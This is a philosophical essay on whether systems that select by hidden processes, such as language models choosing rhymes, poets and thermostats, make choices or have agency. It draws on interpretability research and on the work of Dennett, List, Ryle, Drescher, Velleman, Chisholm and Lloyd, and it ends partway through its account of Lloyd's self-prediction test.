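# Whether a system that selects by a hidden process has agency, and how to test for it

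## Selection, choice and agency, and the ways a process can be hidden

Agency is the capacity to act, and philosophers usually reserve the word for acting toward a goal. Most cases are easy to judge. A person running for a bus has agency, and the bus does not. The hard cases are systems that select one possibility from several by a process nobody can inspect, which can happen even when a system writes a rhyming couplet.

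*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked inside their language model, Claude. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one word at a time. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A poet could easily have written the same line. Neither Claude nor the poet can show how they arrived at "rabbit", so it is hard to tell whether either of them chose the word or produced it without choosing.

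### Selection, choice and agency

Selection is any process that determines which of several possible events happens. A choice is a selection that depends on how the selecting system represents and evaluates the alternatives. Agency is the capacity to choose actions because of the effects one expects them to have.

Selection is very common. A random-number generator that produces a number from one to six selects one of six outcomes, but it does not represent the other five, let alone rank them. A thermostat does slightly more, since it closes a switch when the room's temperature drops below the setting. But it does not represent the warm room that would result from closing the switch or the cold room that would result from leaving it open, so it has no outcomes to compare.

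Choice begins with something like a route planner that runs an explicit search. The program builds possible routes, estimates how long each would take and returns the quickest. The computer stores the alternatives and their scores in memory, and the result depends on those scores. Whether the planner has agency is more contestable. It picks a route because of an estimated arrival time, which is a sort of expectation, but it doesn't drive the route, and a programmer gave it the preference for arriving early.

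Some philosophers would withhold even the word "choice". List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best one. This can be described as choosing, or as following a fixed rule that maps each board position to exactly one next position, with no mention of options. List concludes that treating the machine as a choice-making agent reads too much into it. He notes in a footnote that someone might object that if the rule needs the scores in order to be a rule, the second description has not really eliminated choosing. For the route planner, this objection seems stronger than List's conclusion, because the program works by scoring, and a description without the scores would omit the mechanism. List's standard is understandably higher, since he is asking about free will, which is much more than choice.

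A rhyme that simply turns up because it fits may still be one the poet chose, though someone might object that the poet weighed no candidates. List allows that evaluating one's options can be anything from slow deliberation to a fast, instinctive response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* makes a similar point about what it calls the standard theory of action, on which an action is intentional when the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Defenders of that theory do not require the person to go over any of these consciously.

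At each step, the language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and usually a random draw from those probabilities determines the next word. This is selection, and engineers can observe it. Whether it is also choice depends on what produced the probabilities. If something inside the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings and favoured one of them, the model made a choice by the standard applied to the route planner, but the definition does not settle whether this happened.

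Others draw the boundary of agency differently. In the broadest sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, agency is virtually everywhere, because anything that causes a change acts on something. A narrower proposal, "minimal agency", covers organisms as simple as bacteria, which regulate their interactions with their surroundings to stay alive without representing any goal. On that account no existing artificial system is an agent, since none sustains itself by its own metabolism. A definition based on representing alternatives comes closer to the opposite conclusion, that some artificial systems are agents and bacteria are not.

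Engineers use the word "agent" even more loosely. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that AI research has never agreed on what an agent is, and proposes that an agent must at least make lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements, and presumably neither does a model that supplies one line of verse and stops, whatever went on inside it. This doesn't really conflict with philosophical accounts of agency, because Bent calls this quality "agenticness" and doesn't address the philosophical question. But it does mean that the industry's use of "agent" for a product is poor evidence that the product chooses anything.

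None of these definitions mentions a chooser, meaning the whole system or a part of it that does the choosing. Whether a real choice needs one is a separate question.

### Hidden from whom

A selection is legible when an observer can identify the alternatives, the criterion and the result. The route planner's search, for example, is legible to anyone with access to the program. A selection is opaque when someone cannot read its steps, and it matters a good deal who cannot read them.

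A process can be hidden from an outside observer even when every part of it can be inspected. Engineers can print out every number in a language model, but they cannot interpret most of them. Anthropic writes that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us", and the company's method for tracing them recovered only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A person needed several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words.

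Researchers found internal activity in Claude that represented possible rhymes before the model began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the internal activity of larger Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line altered the rhyme, though the words in between showed no sign of leading up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that small open models settled on the rhyme only when they reached it. It also notes that the original work on Claude found activity for the planned word in only about half of the poems studied, and acknowledges that a plan might exist in a form its own tools do not detect. In opaque systems generally, failing to find a step is weak evidence that the step is missing.

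A process can also be hidden from the system that runs it. Anthropic asked Claude to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that children learn at school, with the carried one. Their suggestion is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. So its account of the sum was not a report on its own workings. (A thermostat cannot report on its switch either, but then it does not report on anything.)

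It also matters whether a process is hidden in practice or in principle. Most software random-number generators are hidden only in practice. They compute each number from the previous one by a fixed formula, so their output looks patternless only to people who don't know the starting value. A generator that takes its numbers from radioactive decay is hidden in principle on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, because there are no steps to read and nothing beforehand determines when the next atom will decay.

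The language model's process is hidden in practice rather than in principle. Anyone who has the model can inspect every operation, but there are billions of them and they are unlabelled. How a poet chooses a rhyme is also hidden in practice, from onlookers and quite possibly from the poet, because nobody can record a working brain in enough detail or would know how to read the recording. No one has shown that it is hidden in principle. Experimenters can stop a model halfway through a couplet, change one part of its internal state and run the same line again as often as they like, which they cannot do with a poet.

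### The intentional stance

Knowing everything about a system's internal workings may not settle every question about it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives an account of belief that starts from prediction. He thinks the common view, that a belief is a brain state which a good enough physiologist could find "in principle (if not yet in practice)", gets only half of the truth.

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. This is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it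 ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Chess players do this constantly. A position may allow many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the player expects the opponent to choose one of those.

Dennett boldly proposes that being a believer is nothing more than being a system for which this method yields many reliable predictions. An obvious objection is that the method works on anything. It correctly predicts that a lectern will stay where it is, for example, if we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to suit.

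Dennett holds that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is a matter of fact. One objection is that this still seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Engineers can do without the stance for a thermostat, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians who were good enough at physics could do without it for human beings. From the Martian point of view, people might then have no beliefs. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still not see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

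Many philosophers accept the intentional stance as a test for agency but not as a definition of it. List compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not what being able to drive consists in. On this view, if the intentional stance works on a system, that is evidence that the system is an agent, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most defenders of the standard theory are realists of this kind, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states with the right content.

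The gap is smaller than it looks, because Dennett argues that his test heavily constrains the internal makeup of anything that passes it well. A simple thermostat could just as easily regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. As it gains an eye that can spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes harder to find anything else it could be controlling. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition with a similar effect. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all, so saying that it wants food connects facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. A simple thermostat does badly by that standard, since one mechanism explains every closing of the switch.

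An observer can infer almost nothing from a single line of the couplet about the process that produced it. One model might select "rabbit" before starting the line and another only at the last word, but an observer who assumes "it is trying to rhyme" will predict both equally well. If agency means being predictable in this way, the two models have it equally. If such predictability is only evidence of agency, how each model selects the word still matters. The model that selects late might also be choosing, since it could weigh candidates at the final word. Anyone who defines choice by how a system represents and evaluates its alternatives has in effect taken the second view.

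### Agency that is only apparent

A system can behave as though it were aiming at an outcome when it is not, and the simplest case is an accidental fit. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any designed object could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so they do not count it as an agent.

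Stored answers can give the same impression. A model that replies "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it may have memorised the reply. Sometimes the objective, the outcome that a selection serves, is real but was supplied by somebody else, as the makers of a thermostat supplied the aim of keeping a room warm.

An intervention is a deliberate change an experimenter makes to one part of a system or its surroundings to see what else changes. It can show more than observation alone, because a record of past behaviour looks the same whether the system was responding to the outcome or its behaviour merely happened to suit that outcome. Only a change in circumstances can distinguish the two cases.

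When Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with the activity for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which showed that it had been using the intermediate step. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", a researcher may be able to read the coming rhyme, "night", from the model's internal state at the line break, even if that state plays no part in producing the rhyme. The state counts as a causally active site of planning only if replacing it with the state from a run with a different target rhyme makes the model substantially more likely to use that rhyme.

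## The argument that a choice can be real without a chooser that can be found

The argument holds that a poet or a language model can choose a word even if no one can find the part that chose it. A poet who ends a line with "rabbit" cannot point to the part of herself that picked the word, and neuroscientists have not found such a part either. Engineers who trace the computation in a language model find arithmetic operations rather than a separate part that chooses.

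1. Suppose that a selection is a choice only if some part of the system chooses it.
2. Then that part must contain a smaller part that does its choosing, and so on without end.
3. No finite system contains an endless series of choosers.
4. So either nothing ever chooses, or some systems choose without containing a part that chooses.
5. People sometimes choose.
6. So choosing is something a whole system can do by means of parts that do not choose.
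7. So failing to find a part that chooses is no evidence that the system does not choose.

Someone who thinks people never choose can accept the regress and stop at step 4. That position is hard to hold if choosing only requires representing and evaluating the alternatives, because a person who compares two trains and takes the faster one does both.

The conclusion is also limited to parts that choose. If researchers searched a system thoroughly and found nothing that represented the alternatives, that would be evidence against choice, though only weak evidence if the system is opaque.

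### Ryle's regress

The endless series comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacks the theory that an act is voluntary because a separate mental act, a "volition", caused it. On this theory, a man who pulls a trigger on purpose first wills the pull, and the willing makes his finger move. Ryle asks whether the willing was itself voluntary. If the man could not help willing, it would be absurd to call the shot voluntary. If he could help it, the theory requires an earlier volition to make this one voluntary, another before that, and so on without end. A defender might say that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Ryle suspects that they would then be neither virtuous nor wicked, which would be a problem for moralists who base their systems on the will.

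He makes the same point about choosing. People sometimes consider several courses of action and choose one, and we can ask whether they chose voluntarily. If every voluntary act must come from a choice, then a voluntary choice must come from a choice to choose. Besides, most voluntary acts don't follow indecision, so choosing between alternatives can't be what makes acts voluntary in general.

Ryle also argues from the lack of evidence for volitions. He notes that nobody reports having performed two slow and difficult volitions before lunch, and that believers in volitions struggle to say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. This argument is much weaker than the regress. People can't report most of what their brains do, so an inner act of choosing could occur without being reported.

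The regress depends on the assumption that the inner chooser needs everything the outer one needs. Dennett allowed helpers inside the head as long as each was stupider than the whole. The series then ends with helpers so stupid that a machine could replace them. In the route planner, one routine lists the roads that leave a junction, another adds up minutes, and a third compares two totals and keeps the smaller. The third routine looks a bit like a chooser, but only the program as a whole compares routes. The routine handles pairs of numbers and would work just as well on prices.

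List similarly says that if a machine had free will, the free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer as a physical device, just as a person has free will but the person's brain, as an organ, does not.

Ryle had his own idea of what to look for instead of a hidden act. Suppose a boy ties a granny knot and we want to know whether he could have tied a reef knot. We find out whether anyone taught him, whether he usually gets it right, and whether he can spot and correct other people's bad knots. This is sensible advice about knots. But Ryle goes on to claim that intelligent performances are not clues to the workings of minds, because they are those workings, and that seems too strong. A model that has memorised "Austin" and a model that works it out by way of Texas give the same performance on that question. (Ryle could fairly reply that they would perform differently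 on others.)

### Older denials of a doer

Philosophers denied that there is a doer behind the deed long before anyone could look for one inside a machine. Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), reported that whenever he looked into himself he found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, but never a self that had them. Nietzsche, in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), compared believing in a doer to separating lightning from its flash and treating the flash as something the lightning does. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, a Buddhist dialogue about two thousand years old, the monk Nagasena asks the king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame. The king says no each time and eventually agrees that "chariot" is a name people use when the parts are together. Nagasena says that his own name works the same way.

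These writers agree that nobody will find the doer, but they disagree about what follows. Nietzsche wanted to discredit the idea that the strong are free to be weak, so for him, losing the doer means losing much of what people mean by choice. The Buddhist texts tend to keep choice without the doer. In one early discourse, a brahmin tells the Buddha that nobody acts by himself, and the Buddha asks how a man who steps forward and back by himself can say this. Similarly, King Milinda's chariot had brought him to his meeting with Nagasena, though no chariot could be found among its parts.

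Hume's report is the weakest evidence of these, since looking inward reveals so little of what goes on in a brain. The chariot is a better argument because the king can see the parts and still can't pick out one that is the chariot.

Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, but it isn't any of the chair's atoms. He thought a self is a similar abstraction, around which the stories a person tells about their life cohere. This explains how talk about selves can be useful without naming any part of the brain. But a self of this kind can't be the chooser, because a centre of gravity doesn't push anything. If Dennett is right about selves, the organism does the choosing, and List quotes him as saying, "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else".

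### Choice as a computation

The argument so far lacks an explanation of how parts that do not choose can make up a system that does. The AI researcher Gary Drescher gave one in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

Drescher asks his audience to imagine a virtual world inside a computer. The program specifies the starting conditions and the rule for calculating everything that happens next, so this world has only one possible history. An agent in it has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went right and fall if it went left. It assigns a positive value to the fruit and a negative value to the fall, so it goes right. Drescher proposes that a choice is just a computation of this kind, which selects an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it.

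Drescher argues that an agent can really choose even if its choice was settled in advance. He compares this to a computer adding up a list of numbers. The total is settled before the computer starts, but nobody infers from this that the computer doesn't really add. He thinks it is just as much of a non sequitur to object that the agent never really chose because it was always going to go right.

The computation still matters even though the outcome is fixed. The agent never goes left because it worked out what would happen if it did. An agent that skipped this step because the future was settled anyway would get less fruit and fall off more cliffs. Anyone building agents that achieve their goals would therefore make them do this computation, and Drescher expects natural selection to favour it too.

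The comparison with adding is good, but it deals with only part of the worry. Many people believe that choosing, unlike adding, requires that the result could have been different.

Drescher's account also has a strange consequence, which he accepts. Let P be the statement that the universe a billion years ago was in a state from which the laws of physics lead to his right hand being up now. In a deterministic universe, P is true if he puts his hand up and false if he keeps it down. He doesn't cause or change the past, but he can reason about what would be the case either way, so by his own definition he has a choice about P. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the definition. Whether he has a choice about P depends largely on what "would be the case" covers, and Drescher admits that he has no precise theory of that. This hardly matters in the case of the fruit and the cliff,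 because the agent's movement there also causes what follows.

### List's three conditions

List sets a higher standard than Drescher, because he is asking about free will. He proposes three conditions, and takes them to be necessary and together sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there is sometimes more than one course of action that it could take.
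- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

He defines control by two counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention controls the movement if (1) she would not have raised her arm without the intention, and (2) she would also raise it in similar circumstances if she had the intention. A reflex fails this test because a knee jerks under the doctor's hammer whatever the patient intends.

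The intention need not be anything over and above the brain. On this occasion it consists in an exact pattern of activity in her neurons. But List holds that such patterns are too fine-grained to control the action. Without that exact pattern, she would probably have had a slightly different one that also amounted to intending to vote yes, and her arm would still have gone up. So the exact pattern fails the first counterfactual, which the intention passes. A researcher who looked only at individual neurons could follow every step from brain to arm and still miss what controlled the action.

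The same two counterfactuals apply to the couplet. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit" in their model, the line ended in "habit", which fits the first counterfactual. Testing the second would require producing the activity in similar circumstances and seeing whether the word follows. Even if both held, they would establish only that the activity controls the word, and not whether the activity is anything like an intention or whether the model had weighed "habit" against "rabbit".

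### Two levels of possibility

Alternative possibilities look like the hardest of List's conditions for a machine to meet. If its program and present state allow only one next step, it has no alternatives to choose between. Humans have the same problem if the laws of physics are deterministic.

Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes two options for those who also want to keep the ability to do otherwise. They can deny that the past is fixed or deny that the laws are, but many philosophers think either denial gives up too much. List (2014) tries to avoid both denials in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* by separating what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. He argues that a world can allow only one physical future while leaving several futures open to an agent.

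He illustrates this with a toy model. A simplified version has four micro-states, a1, a2, b and c, each of which describes the system in complete detail. By a strict law, a1 always leads to b and a2 always leads to c. A coarser description of the same system has three states. The system is in A when it is in either a1 or a2, in B when it is in b, and in C when it is in c.

| Level | State now | What can come next |
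|---|---|---|
| Micro | a1 | b |
| Micro | a2 | c |
| Coarse | A = {a1, a2} | B or C |

At the micro-level, each state can lead to only one next state. At the coarse level, a system in state A can move to B or C, and nothing about A determines which. One coarse state can follow another if at least one of the micro-states that make up the earlier state leads to it. The same system is therefore deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the coarse level. List concludes in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that whether the world is deterministic depends on the level, so the question has no single answer.

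Suppose A is the state of a poet who has just written "grab it", wants a rhyme, and has thought of both "rabbit" and "habit". The micro-states a1 and a2 differ in the charge on a few of her neurons, which is not part of a psychological description of her state. Under that description, both endings are open to her.

What A allows does not depend on what anybody knows. A being who knew every micro-state in the universe would still find that A is compatible with both B and C. The objection that the other ending seems possible only through ignorance therefore fails as it stands, even though anyone who knew that the poet was in a1 would know that "rabbit" was coming.

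List prefers the coarse level because political scientists explaining votes, and economists explaining purchases, assume that people have several options and choose among them based on their preferences. Without those options, their explanations fail, whereas a physicist's description of the same people doesn't mention actions at all. He uses this against the consequence argument, the best-known argument for incompatibilism. The argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither is up to us, our acts aren't either. List calls this a category mistake, because the laws and the remote past belong to the physical level and acts belong to the level of agents.

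A better version of the objection does not depend on knowledge. The poet is always in a1 or a2, never simply in A, and if she is in a1, she cannot, as she is, get to "habit". Several critics have made related arguments. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model on assumptions he says List must accept, and derives from it that an agent cannot do otherwise if physical determinism is true. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example called the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information bears on what an agent can do. In *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, Peck argues that List's possibilities are hypothetical, like those of the traditional compatibilists whom List wants to improve on.

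Even simple devices also have this kind of openness. Suppose a thermostat's coarse state is "set to 20 degrees, in a room between 15 and 25". That state leaves open whether the switch will close, but nobody would say that the thermostat therefore has options. Grouping micro-states together is not enough to show that a system has options, so List also needs his other claim, that an explanation in terms of choices is the best one available.

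A choice in the modest sense doesn't require that the poet, exactly as she was, could have written something else. The critics seem to be right that she couldn't have. List and Dennett disagree about Martin Luther, who supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett thought that this was a free choice even though Luther could not have done otherwise. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. On either reading, what Luther did depended on how he evaluated the alternatives. Likewise, the route planner that rejects a slow road can make a choice even if it couldn't have taken that road with exactly those times in memory, as long as different times would have produced a different route.

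### The disappearing agent

Another objection is that this account loses the agent. J. David Velleman wrote in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that in the usual philosophical story, a person's reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, but "nobody—that is, no person—does anything". The person is merely the place where these events occur. One could say the same of Drescher's agent. Calculations about fruit and a cliff occur and a movement follows, but it isn't obvious why anyone should credit the agent with doing anything.

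Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. As they talk, his remarks become sharper, the friend takes offence, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had added up to a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had produced the sharp remarks. His desires caused an intention, and the intention caused his words, yet he would still be inclined to say that the resolution, rather than he, had been at work.

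So a selection can depend on a system's evaluations and still, in some sense, happen without the system's participation. Anyone who answers Velleman by saying "the whole system chose" has to explain what was missing in this case, where the whole system was also present.

Velleman assigns the agent's role to a mental state rather than an inner chooser. He argues that this role is to stand back from competing motives, judge them as reasons, and add weight to the side with the better reasons. He proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role. A person acts in the full sense when this desire contributes to the behaviour, but not when other motives produce the behaviour without it, as in the quarrel. It has to be this desire because a person can stand back from any particular desire and question it, but the questioning is itself driven by the desire to act on good reasons.

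This avoids Ryle's regress, since a desire is not a little person and doesn't need to choose anything. It is less clear that it solves the problem. A desire to act on reasons is one more state inside the person, and someone who felt like a bystander to the other states might feel like a bystander to this one too. But Velleman does show that there are at least two standards in play. The route planner makes a choice by the weaker one, because its result depends on its scores, but it has no motives to stand back from. Whether a language model has anything that plays the part Velleman describes is an open question, and a much harder one than whether it represents two rhymes. (People whose motives somebody else has implanted raise a further difficulty, about whose objective they serve.)

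### Agents as causes

Some philosophers think that Velleman's problem has no solution if all causes are events. Roderick Chisholm, in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), borrows an example from Aristotle in which a hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. Events in the brain move the hand. Chisholm holds that the man himself causes some of those brain events, and that nothing causes him to do so. In his phrase, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved" when we act. His main reason is that if a man's beliefs and desires caused his act, and he wasn't responsible for having them, then the act was no more up to him than a flood is up to a dam.

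Chisholm, who defends this view, called agent causation, accepts the first half of the argument. He agrees that the chooser is not a part of the person, because it is the whole person. He avoids the regress by treating the person's causing as basic, so that it doesn't need another act to set it off. But he rejects the claim that a person chooses by means of parts that do not choose. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), defends a related view that extends to many animals. She argues that an animal settles what its body will do, which it could not do if the past had already settled it, so this kind of agency requires determinism to be false. If Chisholm or Steward is right, a working account of the mechanism inside a language model would be evidence that the model does not choose.

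Critics usually complain that agent causation explains nothing. Chisholm himself asks how a brain event's just happening differs from the man's causing it, and his answer is more or less that in the second case the man caused it. C. D. Broad had already raised a problem about timing. The man was there all morning, so he alone can't explain why the event occurred at noon and not at eleven.

People still find the view compelling, and Schwarz offers an explanation in *The Mystery of Agency*. In his example, Jack needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or a chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to advise him to take it on the grounds that he would then be immensely rich. When we judge what Jack should do, we think about what would follow from each option and ignore what would have led to it. In doing so,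 we treat his options as though they came from outside the causal order, even though we know that his choice of the bus has causes, such as his bank balance.

Schwarz then considers how he would design a robot with a set of basic motor commands, labelled X2 and so on, and a database of what each one tends to bring about. X2 usually makes the left arm go up, or press against a wall if one is in the way. The database would contain nothing about what causes X2. If it did, the robot might issue a command because it liked the past that went with it, which would be wasted effort, since the robot can't affect the past. A robot built like this would represent its own commands as having effects but no causes, and they would seem to it neither determined nor random. Schwarz suspects that evolution built humans in roughly the same way.

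If so, people would feel like prime movers whether or not they were. The feeling is therefore poor evidence for agent causation, although explaining why people believe something doesn't prove it false. Schwarz agrees with Steward that our thinking about action is committed to something like agent causation, but writes that he has no hope that it is true. His diagnosis also suggests why people expect to find a chooser. The robot's database omits the causes of its commands, and a chooser is the sort of thing one would use to fill that gap.

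### The light switch

The last objection is that the argument proves too much. If a system can choose without containing a chooser, then a light switch can choose. It takes in a push and turns the light on or off, and a thorough search would find nothing inside it that does the choosing. A few people who define choice as any process that turns information into action accept this conclusion. This seems a serious drawback, because if light switches make choices, it is no longer informative to learn that a poet does.

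The objection fails because the argument removes only one requirement for choosing, that a chooser can be found. The system must still represent the alternatives and evaluate them, and the result must depend on the evaluation. No part or state of a light switch represents the dark room or the lit one. If an electrician disconnects the bulb, the switch flips just as before, even though it no longer affects the light. Drescher's agent, by contrast, would go left if it learned that the fruit was on its left and the cliff on its right.

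Harder cases lie in between, and probably no sharp line separates systems that choose from those that don't. A pair of scales tips towards the heavier pan, but the pans hold actual weights rather than representations of alternatives, and what would happen after the scales tipped doesn't affect which way they tip. A one-line program that compares two stored numbers and prints a word comes closer to choosing. Whether it counts depends on whether the numbers represent anything, which depends on how the rest of the system uses them.

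List would not call a chess computer a choice-making agent, but would allow that description for an AI system so complex that every other explanation was practically infeasible. However, every attempt to explain a random-number generator with a sufficiently scrambled program might also fail, and the generator would not be choosing. Describing an opaque system as making choices is therefore justified only if that explanation itself works well, which the failure of other explanations can't show.

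No one can find a chooser in the scrambled generator, the language model or the poet, so we can't use the lack of one to tell them apart. The argument shows that a system can choose even if no chooser can be found in it, but not that the model or the poet chose "rabbit".

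## Whether unpredictability shows that a system chooses

People often call a choice free because nobody could have foreseen it. If unpredictability were a good sign of choice, an observer could conveniently test for it without looking inside the system. List mentions two papers that relate free will in AI to unpredictability, and he disagrees with both.

A hidden process can be predictable. Most people don't know how a lift's controller works, but they know the lift will come when they press the button. A programmer, by contrast, can read every line of a chess program and still not know which move it will play until it has run.

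### Random numbers

Unpredictability is not enough to show that a system chooses. A random-number generator that runs on radioactive decay is about as unpredictable as anything can be, and more so than any human being, but it doesn't weigh alternatives.

Adding randomness to a system that can choose doesn't make its output more of a choice either. Lloyd (2013) observes in *A Turing test for free will* that people usually toss a coin when they can't decide, and then let the result settle the matter. They choose to toss the coin but not how it lands. Similarly, the random draw that picks a language model's next word makes the word harder to predict without making it any more of a choice.

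The physicist Arthur Eddington wrote in 1928 that quantum theory had removed science's objection to free will. Another physicist, Arthur Compton, suggested that the brain might amplify tiny, random quantum fluctuations into decisions. According to Lloyd, both later backtracked. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a free decision is not a random one.

A chooser can have good reasons to be unpredictable. A footballer taking a penalty is more likely to score if the goalkeeper can't guess which way the ball will go. His shot is a choice because he wants to score and thinks that varying his shots will help, not because it is hard to guess, since a machine that fired balls in random directions would be equally hard to guess.

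### Why a decider cannot know its decision in advance

Lloyd, who works on physics and computation at MIT, argues that a system that reasons its way to a decision cannot, in general, know what it will decide until it has gone through the reasoning. He thinks this unpredictability, which would exist even in a deterministic world, explains why people feel free.

He calls anything that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision a "decider". The term covers more than systems that make choices, because it includes thermostats. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He can then treat each decider as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads a description of a problem and answers yes, answers no, or runs forever without answering.

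Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

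Lloyd applies the halting problem to decisions. A method that could predict every decision of every decider would also predict whether each decider ever reaches a decision. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such method. Many decisions are still easy to predict, but Lloyd adds that there is no general way to tell beforehand which ones are.

Real deciders have limited time. A dog, for example, has to fight if it hasn't fled by a certain point. So Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit, measured in steps of computation, and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. One can predict any of these decisions by running the decider until the limit. But Lloyd uses a technique from the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns to show that no general method can always make the prediction within the limit.

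The proof imagines a table of every decider's answer to every problem. A small corner of it might look like this, with one extra row at the bottom:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

The contrary decider predicts what decider 1 will answer to problem 1 and gives the opposite answer. It does the same with decider 2 on problem 2, and so on. If a general method could make these predictions within the time limit, the contrary decider would also finish within the limit, so it would have its own row in the full table, say as decider 50. It would then have to answer problem 50 with the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

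Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that tries to predict itself. A person could find out what she will decide by simulating her own deliberation, but this would take at least as much work as deliberating.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works quickly for every decider, but somebody can still predict one particular decider. Lloyd gives an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would, with hardly any effort. So Lloyd goes too far when he claims that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider.

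The theorem also applies to the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could go through the same steps sooner. Lloyd imagines one that simulates a brain and announces the brain's decision before the brain reaches it. Somebody else would then know the decision in advance, though the brain's owner still would not.

More importantly for the question of choice, the proof doesn't depend on whether the system evaluates alternatives. Consider a program that checks the even numbers above two in order and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians spent more than two centuries without working out whether it would ever stop. The program is deterministic and very hard to predict, but it isn't choosing whether to stop.

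### Lloyd's test

In Turing's original test, people question a machine that tries to pass for human. Lloyd proposes a test that a system gives itself, with four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

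A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says a system that answers yes to all four is lying, because his theorem rules out that combination.

A thermostat passes the first two questions but fails the third. It is a decider, but it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and cannot model anything, including itself. A phone's operating system does much better. It decides which programs run, when to interrupt them and how much memory each one gets, and it has to include itself in these calculations. Given enough extra memory, it could simulate any other computer. It also has to run its scheduling algorithms to determine their results.

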